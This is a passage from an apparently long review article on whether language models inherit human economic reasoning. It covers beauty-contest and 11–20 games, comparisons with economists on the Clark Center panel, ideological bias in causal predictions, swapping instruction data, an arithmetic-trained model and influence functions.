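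A request for 19 is also ambiguous, because the model may be unable to reason further or may expect a naive opponent. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (August 2026) uses several games, including a five-player version of this one, and tells the model how deeply the other players reason, which could separate these explanations. A model that still asks for 19 against opponents who ask for 18 has failed to work out the reply.

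Guessing games measure the same kind of reasoning. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever is closest to two thirds of the average. Random guesses would average 50, so a player who expects them picks 33. A player who expects everyone to pick 33 picks 22, and the process ends at 0, the equilibrium. If a player's guess is g, the number of steps is

k = ln(g/50) / ln(2/3)

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) repeated sixteen such experiments with Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people in the original two-thirds game guessed 36.73 on average, while the models' averages ranged from 2.80 to 22.24. These guesses correspond to about 0.8 steps of reasoning for people and between 2 and 7 for the models. The human average is quite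 stable, since *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) reports an average of 36.56 for a new group's initial suggestions.

Reasoning through more steps does not necessarily win more often. Two thirds of these people's average guess of 36.73 is 24.5, so a guess of 22 would do well, while a guess of 3 would be further from the target than the average guess. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes the models as "too smart" in this sense, whether their opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists.

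With only two players, the game is much simpler to solve because the lower number always wins. If one player picks 10 and the other 40, the average is 25 and the target is 16.7, so 10 wins. A player who picks 0 therefore can't lose, and game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. The models picked low numbers, but Alekseenko and colleagues found that none of the models' written explanations correctly showed why 0 is safe. People often miss this too, so the oversight is humanlike, but it is odd that the models make it after taking so many more steps of reasoning than people do.

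The models did react to changes as people do. They guessed higher when the target depended on the highest number instead of the average, and when the prompt told them to be angry. Among Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the smallest guessed as high as people or higher, and the largest guessed close to 0. The small models' resemblance to people is weak evidence that they inherited the pattern from human text, because if guesses fall from about 50 towards 0 as models improve, they have to pass the human average on the way.

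Models thus stop reasoning too early in the 11–20 game and go too far in guessing games, though both test the same ability. Gao and colleagues suspect that memory explains the difference. Their models correctly recited the instructions for the guessing game 75% to 100% of the time, but almost never those for the 11–20 game. A model that has read about the guessing game has also read that the solution is 0. Alternatively, the newer models in the guessing study may reason better. *K-Level Reasoning* (2024) reports only 0.25 steps for GPT-4 in a guessing game, against 0.87 for undergraduates in a laboratory. Settling this would require giving both games to the same models.

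### Human-like, more rational, or neither

The table sorts the main results by how the models compare with people. Some results could go in more than one row. For example, a rational employer would also react to the minimum wage as the models did, and the snow-shovel answers are human-like only if a guess about the participants' politics is correct. "More rational" means closer to the textbook solution, which can lose in a guessing game against real people.

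| Compared with people | Result | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | Preference for the current budget (Horton and colleagues) | Five models, 2023 to early 2025 |
| Human-like | Different choices when the same money appears as a gain or a loss (Bini and colleagues) | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2023 to 2024 |
| More rational | Most probability questions and short-term forecasts (Bini and colleagues) | Large models, 2023 to 2024 |
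| More rational | Lotteries at their expected value, unless the prompt says the model is bad at maths (Horton and colleagues) | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek, 2024 |
| More rational | Low numbers in guessing games (Alekseenko and colleagues) | Five models, 2024 to 2025 |
| Neither | Even splits when a refusal is no threat, and jobs that pay less than the benefit (Cook and colleagues) | Most of ten open-weight models, 2024 to 2025 |
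| Neither | More generosity when nobody can refuse (Polachek and colleagues) | Five of ten models, 2023 to 2025 |
| Neither | Requests for 19 or 20 in the 11–20 game (Gao and colleagues) | Most of eight models, 2023 to early 2024 |

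## Economic judgement: causes, policies and expert opinion

The claim that a higher minimum wage will reduce employment is a judgement about how an economy works and may be false, whereas offering $4 of $10 in an ultimatum game is a choice. Few people write down how they would divide $10, but economists, journalists and voters write extensively about wages, tariffs and taxes. If models reproduce human reasoning anywhere, they should do so here. It is also especially hard to rule out that a model is recalling an argument it has read, because published arguments usually include their conclusions.

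The people who wrote the training text don't all reason about economics in the same way. An economist may object to rent control because it discourages building, while a tenant may support it because their rent has gone up twice in a year. A student may know the theory but misapply it. Of these three groups, economists have left the best records of what they think.

### Fifteen models and 179 economists

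The Clark Center's expert panels, formerly the IGM panels, ask prominent academic economists whether they agree with propositions about economic policy. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) collected 45,983 answers from 179 of these economists to 885 propositions published between November 2011 and January 2026. They put the same propositions to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They told each model that it was an expert academic economist and asked for one of five answers, a short reason and a confidence rating from 1 to 10.

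Gemini 3.0 Flash had the best result, giving the economists' most common answer 64.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 did so 63.6% of the time, and Grok 4.1 came last with 45.2%. The average economist gave the most common answer 52.4% of the time, less often than 13 of the 15 models, even though the economists' own votes determine which answer is most common.

The models used the five answers differently from the economists:

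| Answer | Economists | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| No opinion | 17.9% | not offered |

A program that always answered "agree" would match a randomly chosen economist who expressed a view 41% of the time, and would be within one step 82% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within one step of the most common answer on 96.6% of propositions, which is less impressive against that baseline.

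Gürdal and Torul suspect that training on human preferences taught the models to avoid answering "strongly agree". To check whether the models agreed more strongly than their answers showed, they compared each model's written reason with five reference justifications, one for each possible answer, and converted the similarities into probabilities. On this measure, "strongly agree" received 22.3% of the probability. But small differences in similarity have a large effect, because each answer's probability is proportional to exp(similarity/0.01). A difference of 0.01 makes one answer 2.7 times as likely as another. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models tested, also wrote the reference justifications. The models may agree more strongly than their answers show, but noise in the measure could produce a similar result.

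Models did worse on propositions that divided the economists. The models' errors grew slightly over the years, but about 74% of that trend disappeared once Gürdal and Torul controlled for how much the economists disagreed and how many were uncertain. They conclude that models depend on a clear consensus in their training text.

But the most common answer to a disputed question is harder for anyone to match. If 40% of economists agree, 35% are uncertain and 25% disagree, a randomly chosen economist gives the most common answer only 40% of the time. Two economists gave the same answer 46.5% of the time on the third of propositions with the least disagreement, and 31.2% of the time on the third with the most. Two models gave the same answer 79.6% and 61.0% of the time, respectively. A model that reasoned exactly like an economist would therefore also have done worse on the disputed propositions.

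Over all propositions, two models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 39.1% for two economists. Models from the same developer agreed only slightly more often than models from different ones (70.8% against 69.2%). Some of this agreement must arise because the models all rarely answer "strongly agree", but as a group they are still less like the panel than like one moderate economist answering 15 times. The economists who reported the most confidence were less likely to give the most common answer than those with moderate confidence, perhaps because people who hold a minority view tend to be sure of it. The models as a group showed no such decline at the highest confidence.

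### Which economists the models agree with

American economists sometimes divide their profession into "freshwater" departments near the Great Lakes, which tend to trust markets, and "saltwater" departments on the coasts, which see more need for government. Gürdal and Torul counted Chicago and the Hoover Institution as freshwater, and Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as saltwater. They found that 13 of the 15 models had a statistically significant tendency to match freshwater economists, which they describe as a bias towards market-oriented views.

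That description is too strong, because the comparison is with economists at other institutions, not with the saltwater group. GPT-5.2 was 1.80 percentage points more likely to match a freshwater economist than one from elsewhere, and 1.89 points more likely to match a saltwater one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 3.78 and 1.85. The freshwater figure was larger for only 10 of the 15 models. If each model were equally likely to favour either group, 10 or more would favour freshwater about 15% of the time, and more often if the models' answers are correlated, as they are here.

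The models' written reasons leaned the other way. Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulate the views of Daron Acemoglu of MIT and John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution. On the 346 propositions where the simulated economists were at least two steps apart, the reasons of 14 models were closer to the simulated Acemoglu's. This mainly shows that the direction of the lean depends on how one measures it. A later section discusses whether such reasons reflect a model's computation.

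The lean in the votes may not be political. Whatever their views on markets, economists who seldom answer "strongly agree" will match these models more often. Consistent with this, all 15 models matched confident economists less often than hesitant ones. If freshwater economists on the panel tend to choose milder answers, that alone would make them look closer to the models.

### The test at the training cutoff

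Gürdal and Torul also tried to separate recall from reasoning by comparing a model's errors before and after its training cutoff. The test has four steps:

1. Take the propositions published up to a year and a half before or after the model's cutoff.
2. For each proposition, count the steps between the model's answer and the economists' most common answer.
3. Fit one line to the errors before the cutoff and another to the errors after it.
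4. Measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff itself.

A model that recalls what economists said about a proposition should suddenly do worse on propositions they answered after its training cutoff, because it cannot have read those answers, while a model that works out its own answers should do as well as before. The design assumes that nothing else about the propositions changes abruptly at the cutoff.

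For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the error rose by 0.213 steps (p = 0.028), equivalent to about one answer in five moving a step further from the economists' answers. For Claude 3 Haiku, it fell by 0.053 steps, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change (p = 0.664). Gürdal and Torul interpret this as a difference between model families, with Gemini relying on memorised precedents and Claude perhaps generalising to new questions.

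They ran the test on only these two of their 15 models because the newer models had too few propositions after their cutoffs. With two tests, the usual Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, and the Gemini result (p = 0.028) is slightly above it. If neither model's error really jumped, two independent tests would still produce at least one p-value of 0.028 or lower about 5.5% of the time.

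The claim that the two models differ is even weaker, since a significant result for one model and an insignificant result for the other don't amount to a significant difference. The p-values imply standard errors of about 0.10 for Gemini and 0.12 for Claude. If the estimates are independent, the difference of 0.266 between the two jumps has a standard error of about 0.16 and a p-value of about 0.09. Even a significant difference would be little evidence about the two companies' methods, because the comparison includes only one old model from each.

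Even if the jump at the cutoff were certain, it would have more than one explanation. After the cutoff, a model lacks both the economists' answers and the news. If a proposition concerns a tariff that a government announced last month, the model may reason well from outdated facts. If there were no jump, that wouldn't prove the model was reasoning either, because many new propositions continue arguments that economists have had in print for decades. A fairer test would describe the recent facts in the prompt and check whether the jump remains.

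Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models' apparent expertise often rests on dense training data rather than economic reasoning. Their results are compatible with that, but Gürdal and Torul infer the density of the training data from the economists' agreement and the publication date rather than measuring it. The decline on disputed propositions has the simpler explanation given above, and the cutoff result is borderline.

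### Research agents on crowded and empty topics

Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, tried to measure density in a University of Zurich project called Autonomous Policy Evaluation. In this project, AI agents choose a question, download public data, analyse it and write a complete economics paper. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compares papers in pairs, including some published papers by people, and the wins and losses determine chess-style ratings.

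To measure how crowded a topic is, Zampa converted each paper's abstract into a vector and compared it with those of 1.67 million economics abstracts from 2000 onwards. The score uses the 100 most similar abstracts:

S = (1/100) Σ exp((s − 1)/τ)

Here s is the similarity between two abstracts, which is 1 when their vectors are identical, and τ sets how quickly the weight falls as similarity decreases. At τ = 0.1, an abstract with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.37 to the sum, and one with a similarity of 0.7 adds 0.05. A paper on a heavily studied topic has many close neighbours and therefore a high score.

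Among 928 papers by AI agents, a score one standard deviation higher on this measure was associated with 45 more rating points (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). On the usual chess scale, that raises the chance of beating an otherwise equal paper from 50% to 56%. Among the 41 papers by people, the same difference in score was associated with 11 more points (95% confidence interval −34 to 56). The agents therefore seem to do somewhat better on familiar topics, as expected if they reuse what they have read.

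It is much less clear whether people differ from the agents in this respect, because the human interval also includes the agents' 45 points. Zampa tested the difference directly and found it significant for a more cautious version of the rating, but not for the rating itself. The 41 human papers all came from top journals, so they are weak evidence of how ordinary economists cope with unfamiliar topics. A language model judged the papers and, as Zampa acknowledges, may have rated some higher because they resembled others it had seen. Crowded topics probably also have better public data and well-tested methods, which would help any author.

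Overall, human papers had an average rating of 1743, against 1263 for the agents' papers. With that gap, a typical human paper should beat a typical AI paper about 94% of the time.

### Causal claims and political direction

Questions with an established answer test bias more precisely than opinion questions do, because they show which way a wrong answer leans. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) started from 10,490 findings in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding has a cause, an effect, a description of the setting and a result, which can be an increase, a decrease, no significant effect or a mixed effect. For example, the cause might be a higher corporate tax rate and the effect business investment.

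Four language models, without seeing the results, predicted what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. Two economics professors reviewed a sample of 126 findings and accepted well over 90% of the classifications. The published result matched one of the two expectations in 878 of the 1,056 cases, the interventionist one in 507 and the free-market one in 371.

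Lee and colleagues then asked 20 models to predict the results. On average, the models were right in 70.3% of cases where the interventionist expectation was correct and 59.8% of cases where the market expectation was correct. Seventeen of the 20 models did better on the interventionist cases. The gap was largest for healthcare (20.2 points) and smallest for trade (1.0 point), and it hardly changed when the two groups of questions were equally difficult.

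A gap like this could arise without any political preference. The interventionist side is right in 57.7% of these cases, so a model that has absorbed the literature should lean that way when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest at that rate. Its accuracy will be

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.577 = 70.4%

when the interventionist side is right, and

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.423 = 59.6%

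when the market side is right. These are almost exactly the averages that Lee and colleagues observed. They do mention that the mix of published results may contribute to the bias, but this calculation suggests it could account for nearly all of the average gap. Equalising the difficulty of the questions doesn't help, because it leaves the model's expectations from the literature unchanged.

The direction of the errors is a better sign of bias, since a model that guesses at the published rate makes equally many errors each way. Lee and colleagues calculate

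B = 100 × (interventionist errors − market errors) / all errors

The share of errors leaning towards intervention exceeded the share leaning towards markets by an average of 2.3 percentage points for closed models and 7.3 for open-weight ones. The tilt in open-weight models is real but small. Llama 3.1-8B had an accuracy gap of 9.3 points in favour of intervention, although its errors leaned slightly towards markets.

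Individual models differ from the average in both directions. Qwen 3-8B had a gap of 20.3 points, more than the 15.4 that pure guessing at the published rate would produce. Its base model had a gap of 9.9, so post-training seems to have widened the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had gaps at or slightly below zero, although at Gemini's accuracy, guessing at the published rate should still leave a gap of about 5 points.

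None of this shows that the models inherited the tilt from economists, because economists didn't answer the disputed questions. *EconCausal* (2025), the study behind the dataset, did have three economists answer ten questions for each task. They scored lower than the models on the first task, but there were too few answers to show which way economists' errors lean.

A model's beliefs about causes may also differ from its preferences among policies. *Left Leaning Models* (2025) had models rate economic policies with varying consequences, to measure how much each consequence affected the ratings. Inflation had more effect when the policy was monetary, and public debt had more effect when it was about tax, as one would hope, but overall the models leaned left. A model could weigh unemployment heavily in such a rating and still predict the effects of a minimum wage without bias.

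### Students' mistakes

Language models may make the same mistakes as economics students, since the web is full of both lecture notes and incorrect homework answers. An economics teacher's anecdote in Econlib's *A chat on supply and demand* fits this idea. The teacher asked ChatGPT a question that students usually get wrong, and ChatGPT got it wrong too. After a clarifying question, it used terms such as equilibrium and quantity demanded without connecting them coherently, and the teacher compared the result to students' exam answers.

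One question can't establish a pattern, and neither can exam scores. Geerling, Mateer and colleagues (2023) reported in *ChatGPT has Aced the Test of Understanding in College Economics* that ChatGPT outscored 91% of students on the microeconomics part of a standard American test and 99% on the macroeconomics part. These percentiles don't show whether ChatGPT chose the same wrong options as the students. To find out, researchers would have to record how many students chose each option.

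Knowing which part of a problem a model gets wrong would also help. *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) divides the microeconomics of supply and demand into 58 elements, each a separate skill, and groups them into five broad settings: basic mathematics, what consumers buy, what firms produce, how markets set prices, and whether the outcome is efficient. The last setting depends on the earlier ones, so a model that misjudges efficiency might be unable to find the market price, or might find it but not know how to use it.

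Each element comes in several forms. A question on profit maximisation, for example, might ask for the highest possible profit or for the amount of labour that achieves it. Raman and colleagues wrote templates with blanks for the numbers, then had GPT-4o rewrite them for up to ten subject areas, from medicine to gambling, and five narrative perspectives. They checked the subject-area rewrites by hand. A program fills in fresh numbers, so memorised answers are of little use.

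The 27 models in their study, all from 2024 or earlier, varied widely between elements. OpenAI's o1-preview was the best on every element, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently miscalculated deadweight loss, the value that a market loses when something prevents worthwhile trades. Suppose that buyers will pay 20 − Q dollars for the Qth unit of a good and sellers need Q dollars to supply it. They trade 10 units. With a tax of $4 a unit, they trade only 8, since that is where the buyer's price exceeds the seller's by $4. The two lost trades form a triangle, and the deadweight loss is its area:

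½ × 4 × 2 = $4

A model that answers $8 has probably forgotten the ½, while one that answers $32 has calculated the tax revenue, 4 × 8.

In this invented example, $32 is what Raman and colleagues call a "near-miss", a correct answer to a simpler or different question. They found such answers in several parts of the test. Models also often worked backwards from the answer options instead of solving the problem, a trick familiar to students. These errors sound human, and students may well make them too. But working backwards is also an efficient shortcut that a model could find without copying an example, and the results cover only models, so they can't show whether students fail on the same elements.

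A newer test, *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), would be a good basis for comparing models with graduate students. It tested 38 models on 60 graduate microeconomics problems, which were kept private so that they wouldn't enter training data. Each problem has four versions, so researchers can separate the effect of a red herring, an irrelevant detail that might mislead the reader, from the difficulty of the problem. If graduate students solved the same versions, researchers could see whether the same details mislead students and models, and whether they lead to the same wrong answers.

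### What households and forecasters expect

Surveys have recorded another kind of economic judgement, expectations about inflation or growth, for decades. Leland Bybee's *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (2023) is an early study of the expectations that models produce. According to Gürdal and Torul's summary of this paper and a later one by other researchers, models give plausible macroeconomic forecasts for periods covered by their training data, but are less disciplined than professional forecasters in taking in new information, particularly when the economy changes course or supply is disrupted.

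Plausible forecasts for a past period are hard to interpret because the model may have read what happened. Suppose forecasters expected 2% inflation in some year and prices rose by 7%. A model that "forecasts" 7% has probably recalled the outcome. If it gives 2%, it may have reasoned as the forecasters did or recalled their published forecast. The weakness with new information counts somewhat against the inheritance hypothesis, since revising forecasts is a large part of how forecasters reason.

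Predicting what households do and believe has also proved difficult. *HouseholdBench* (2026) tests such predictions against survey data in five areas of economic behaviour. Overall, no language model beat XGBoost, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees, although Anthropic's Fable 5.1 came close. On numerical questions, small open-weight models outperformed the leading models after researchers had trained the small ones further and combined 16 predictions for each question. General text evidently doesn't supply everything a model needs to predict households, but a model that predicts them badly might still have picked up some of their reasoning.

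Economists, students and households have mostly answered different questions, so these results can't show whose judgements models resemble most. The prompts also favour economists, because Gürdal and Torul told the models to answer as expert economists, as did Lee and colleagues. If models simulate whichever writer the context suggests, a prompt that describes a tenant or a first-year student could produce different answers. Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared economic experts with average Americans in 2013. Researchers could put the same propositions to economists, students and the public, and to models told to answer as each group. This would show whether a model's answers move towards those of the group named in the prompt.

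## Tracing reasoning patterns back to the training text

If a model judges rent control the way a tenant would, it may have learned to do so from tenants, from economists who write about tenants, or from the people who rated its answers. To find out which, researchers have to change something the model learns from and see whether its answers change, because asking it more questions about rent won't identify the source.

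### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Each normally has its own instruction dataset, the worked examples that turn it into an assistant. OLMo's is Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5's is Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model on each dataset three times, with a different random seed each time, which changes such things as the order of the examples. This produced twelve models. They measured 32 biases in each, mostly with the bias scores of Malberg and colleagues.

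If instruction data causes the biases, two models with the same instruction data should have similar scores. If pretraining causes them, two models with the same base model should. Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and used a silhouette score to measure how well the points fall into groups. For one model, the score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the model's average distance to the others in its own group and b is its average distance to the models in the other group. A score near 1 means that the model sits close to its own group and far from the other. A score of 0 means that it is equally far from both, and a negative score means that it is closer to the wrong one. The score for a whole grouping is the average over all the models.

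Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and grouping at random scored 0.014. Two models with the same base model were 1.183 apart on average, and two with different base models were 1.327 apart, which gives a score of roughly (1.327 − 1.183)/1.327 = 0.109. Models with different base models were therefore only about 12% further apart than models with the same one, and the difference for instruction data was about 4%.

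Grouping the models by base model works better than grouping them by instruction data, but neither grouping is strong. By a common rule of thumb, a silhouette score below 0.25 shows no clear structure. When Itzhak and colleagues compared 6,000 scores for single scenarios instead of 32 averages, the gap narrowed to 0.066 for base model against 0.034 for instruction data, and both groupings were better than chance.

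OLMo and T5 also differ in ways other than their pretraining text, and any of these differences could affect the biases. T5 is larger, processes the question in one part of the network and writes the answer in another, and learned in pretraining to fill gaps in a text rather than to continue it. Itzhak and colleagues partly address this by testing versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on Tulu-2 or on a set of shared ChatGPT conversations. Llama 2 and Mistral have very similar architectures, and the biases of the trained versions again grouped by base model. But the developers of Llama 2 and Mistral haven't published the pretraining text, so outside researchers can't identify what in it might be responsible.

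The direction of the biases is also awkward for the inheritance hypothesis. On valid arguments, OLMo had a belief-bias score of −0.32 after training on its usual instruction data, and T5 had one of 0.50. A negative score is the opposite of the human bias. Both base models had scored close to zero, so whatever pretraining had fixed stayed hidden until then. After the swap, most of the models built on OLMo were still negative and most of those built on T5 were still positive. Pretraining therefore seems to have set the direction, but in OLMo's case it was a direction that people don't show. Both base models learned largely from web pages. If web pages pass on people's belief bias, both models should have it. (On invalid arguments they did, with scores of 0.53 and 0.39.)

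### Copying a bias from the prompt

A model might also pick up a bias from reports about people who have it, without learning from those people's own writing. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested a version of this by putting such reports into prompts. GPT-4o's loss-aversion coefficient was 1.09 with no abstract, 1.79 after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion in people, and 1.04 after one that reported almost none. With the full papers instead of the abstracts, it was 1.52 after the paper reporting strong loss aversion and 1.08 after the other. The Qwen model's coefficient changed much less, from 1.05 to 1.17.

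These results may show that the models were following instructions more than copying. The prompt in this study, the paper's fourth, told them to answer using only the information provided. An abstract about loss aversion contains hardly anything relevant to whether to accept a coin-toss bet except how people behave, so a model that follows the instruction has little choice but to use that.

The third study had no such instruction, which makes it better evidence. The prompt described an invented experiment in which most people either avoided losses or took gambles freely. The experiment had 10,583 participants in some prompts and 43 in others. When most participants avoided losses, GPT-4o's coefficient was 1.26 for the large sample and 1.22 for the small one. When most took gambles freely, it was 1.07 for both. Qwen's coefficient was 1.74 in both loss-averse versions and 0.94 and 0.93 in the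 others. A sample of 43 people affected the models' coefficients about as much as one of 10,583. Yechiam and Tarabeih take this as a sign of shallow copying, but it could equally be a human-like mistake, since people are known to trust small samples too much.

The models copied people's preferences less often when doing so cost them money. In the experiment with the two invented currencies, they followed people's currency preference in 37.5% of sessions when this was free, and in 17% when it meant giving up half of the expected winnings.

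All of this concerns text in a prompt, which doesn't change the model's parameters. In pretraining, a paper on loss aversion is one document among billions, and the model learns to predict the paper's words rather than to act on its findings.

### A model trained only on sums

The strongest result for a rival account comes from a model trained on equations, without any sentences. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) describes a network of about 10 million parameters trained on a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. Equations like this one give the expected value of a gamble, in this case a 50% chance of winning 100. Others give the present value of a delayed payment, which shrinks with each period of waiting.

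The training data contained no human reasoning, but it slightly reflected human life because the numbers in the equations had realistic frequencies. Probabilities near 0 and 1 were much more common than those in the middle, as they are in English phrases about chance. Small amounts were more common than large ones, as they are among debits from British bank accounts.

The model only does sums, so it can't choose between two gambles. Zhu and colleagues instead fed it the expected-value calculation for each option and recorded its internal activity in the last layer, a list of numbers called an embedding. They had one embedding for option A, one for option B and one for the difference between them. A logistic regression then turned these into a prediction:

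P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + w₁·e₁ + w₂·e₂ + w₃·e₃)))

Here e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the three embeddings, c is a constant, and the w terms are weights on the numbers in each embedding. Zhu and colleagues chose the weights to fit people's choices. Each embedding has 320 numbers, so there can be 960 weights, and a regression that flexible will also fit noise. Cross-validation, in which the regression is fitted to 90% of the problems and predicts the remaining 10%, therefore gives the fairest figures. The table shows the share of the variation in human choices that the regression explained in cross-validation, for the largest dataset of each kind.

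| Source of the predictions | Risky choices | Delayed choices |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic model, realistic frequencies | 57.7% | 83.7% |
| Arithmetic model, all numbers equally frequent | 56.4% | 81.5% |
| Arithmetic model, realistic frequencies but scrambled answers | 38.5% | 68.3% |
| The same network before any training | 33.1% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, given the problems in words | 54.0% | 89.9% |
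| A network trained directly on human choices | 62.3% | 84.9% |

The arithmetic model did about as well as Llama 3, which has thousands of times more parameters and learned from a vast amount of human text. Training the arithmetic model on as few as 10,000 equations gave almost the same result. If Llama 3 learned how people reason about risk from its training text, it's surprising that it had so little advantage over a model trained on arithmetic.

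But the regression was fitted to human choices, which limits what the result means. Even with embeddings from an untrained network, a regression explained a third of the variation in risky choices and half of that in delayed ones. All the information about real people's choices in the predictions comes from the regression's fitted weights. The result therefore shows that human choices can be predicted from the embeddings, not that the model would choose as people do. Before cross-validation, Llama 3's embeddings of the worded problems explained 66% of the variation in risky choices, while the choices the model actually favoured explained only 14%.

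Zhu and colleagues also looked at the shape of the embeddings, which doesn't depend on the regression. They reduced the embedding of each probability and each amount to a single number and plotted the results. The curves resembled those that prospect theory gives for people. Mid-range probabilities lay close together, and the curve was steeper for losses than for gains, with a loss-aversion coefficient of 1.4. This is probably because the network learned to distinguish common numbers more finely than rare ones. People encounter the same frequencies and may have adapted to them in the same way, in which case the network didn't copy these patterns from people.

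The table is evidence against part of this explanation of human-like attitudes to risk. The model for which all numbers were equally frequent had less human-like curves but predicted human choices almost as well, so the shape of the curves can't explain much of the predictive accuracy.

Models can also learn skills for tasks with a right answer from data other than human text. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that pretraining on sequences from simple algorithms improves particular skills in algorithmic reasoning. Large models had human text to learn from as well, so these results don't show that their reasoning came from numbers or algorithms. But the results do mean that a human-like attitude to risk is only weak evidence that a model learned it from human text.

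### Which documents matter

Instead of building new models, researchers can ask which documents an existing model depends on. The obvious method is to remove a document, train the model again and see how its answer changes. For millions of documents that is impossible, so researchers estimate the change with influence functions:

influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and f is the log-probability the model gives an answer. ∇L(x, θ) describes how training on document x changes the parameters. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss over all the training data curves as the parameters change. ∇f(θ) describes how the answer's log-probability changes with the parameters. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely.

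A model with a single parameter shows how this works. Suppose that three documents state prices of $2, $4 and $9, and that training sets θ to the value that minimises the average of ½(θ − x)², which is the mean, $5. The gradient of the loss on the $9 document is 5 − 9 = −4, and the Hessian is 1, so giving the document a little extra weight ε would raise θ by about 4ε. Removing the document corresponds to ε = −1/3, so the method predicts that θ will fall by 4/3, to about $3.67. Retraining without it gives $3. The method predicts the right direction but underestimates the fall, because the removed document is a third of the data. With millions of documents, this particular error becomes negligible.

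Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions were simple math problems: two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

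For factual questions, the models seemed to depend on documents that contain the answer. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger one's. For reasoning questions, Ruis and colleagues found the answer among the top 500 only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. They found answers to single steps of 13 of the 20 sums in lower-ranked documents, so the answers weren't simply missing from the sample.

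The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For the slope questions, they included a JavaScript function that computes (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) and a multiple-choice exercise on the same formula. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Control questions with similar wording but no calculation mostly showed no such pattern. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by applying procedures learned from many documents, rather than by looking up answers.

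This is some of the best evidence that models learn methods, and not just conclusions, from their training text, but it doesn't show that they calculate as the writers did. Ruis and colleagues measured influence on the whole written solution, including phrases like "let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses". A document could make those phrases more likely without affecting how the network multiplies 3 by 7. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the correlation comes from the way the steps are formatted. In the example of carrying the 1 described earlier, Claude seems to have learned the explanation from people and the calculation in some other way.

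The study also covers only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data, so it may have missed a few rare documents that the models rely on. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely because the documents they found were so plainly relevant. The analysis leaves out instruction data and covers only problems with one right answer. Mistakes are the interesting case for the inheritance hypothesis. If a model says that a $100 coat costs $100 again after its price rises 20% and then falls 20%, one could rank the training documents by their influence on that answer. The inheritance hypothesis predicts that the top documents would be passages in which people cancel the percentages, whereas recall predicts articles about the mistake.

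It is doubtful that influence functions are good enough for this. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the formula assumes a fully trained model, but developers usually stop training earlier. The formula also handles only one document at a time. If ten thousand web pages explain how to find a slope, removing any one changes almost nothing, but removing all of them might change a lot.

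Sindlinger and colleagues tested the method on small models for which they knew the right answer. They trained one model on the full training text and another on the same text without any sentences that had a certain feature, then kept the test questions that only the first model got right. For these questions, influence functions should point to the removed sentences. Up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences had the feature for phrases like "there are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself". An ordinary keyword search found the reflexives every time. Many of the other sentences that influence functions picked were still loosely relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

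The method worked less well for facts. In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the most influential sentences for facts such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned both names, and 66% mentioned just one, although one would expect sentences about both to matter most. The method also favoured very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The bias towards short fragments shouldn't affect the results of Ruis and colleagues, whose documents all had 512 tokens, but the loose matching might. For example, a document could score highly for a question about a coin toss because it mentions coins and dollars, rather than because anyone in it weighs a loss against a gain.

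### Editing the text and retraining

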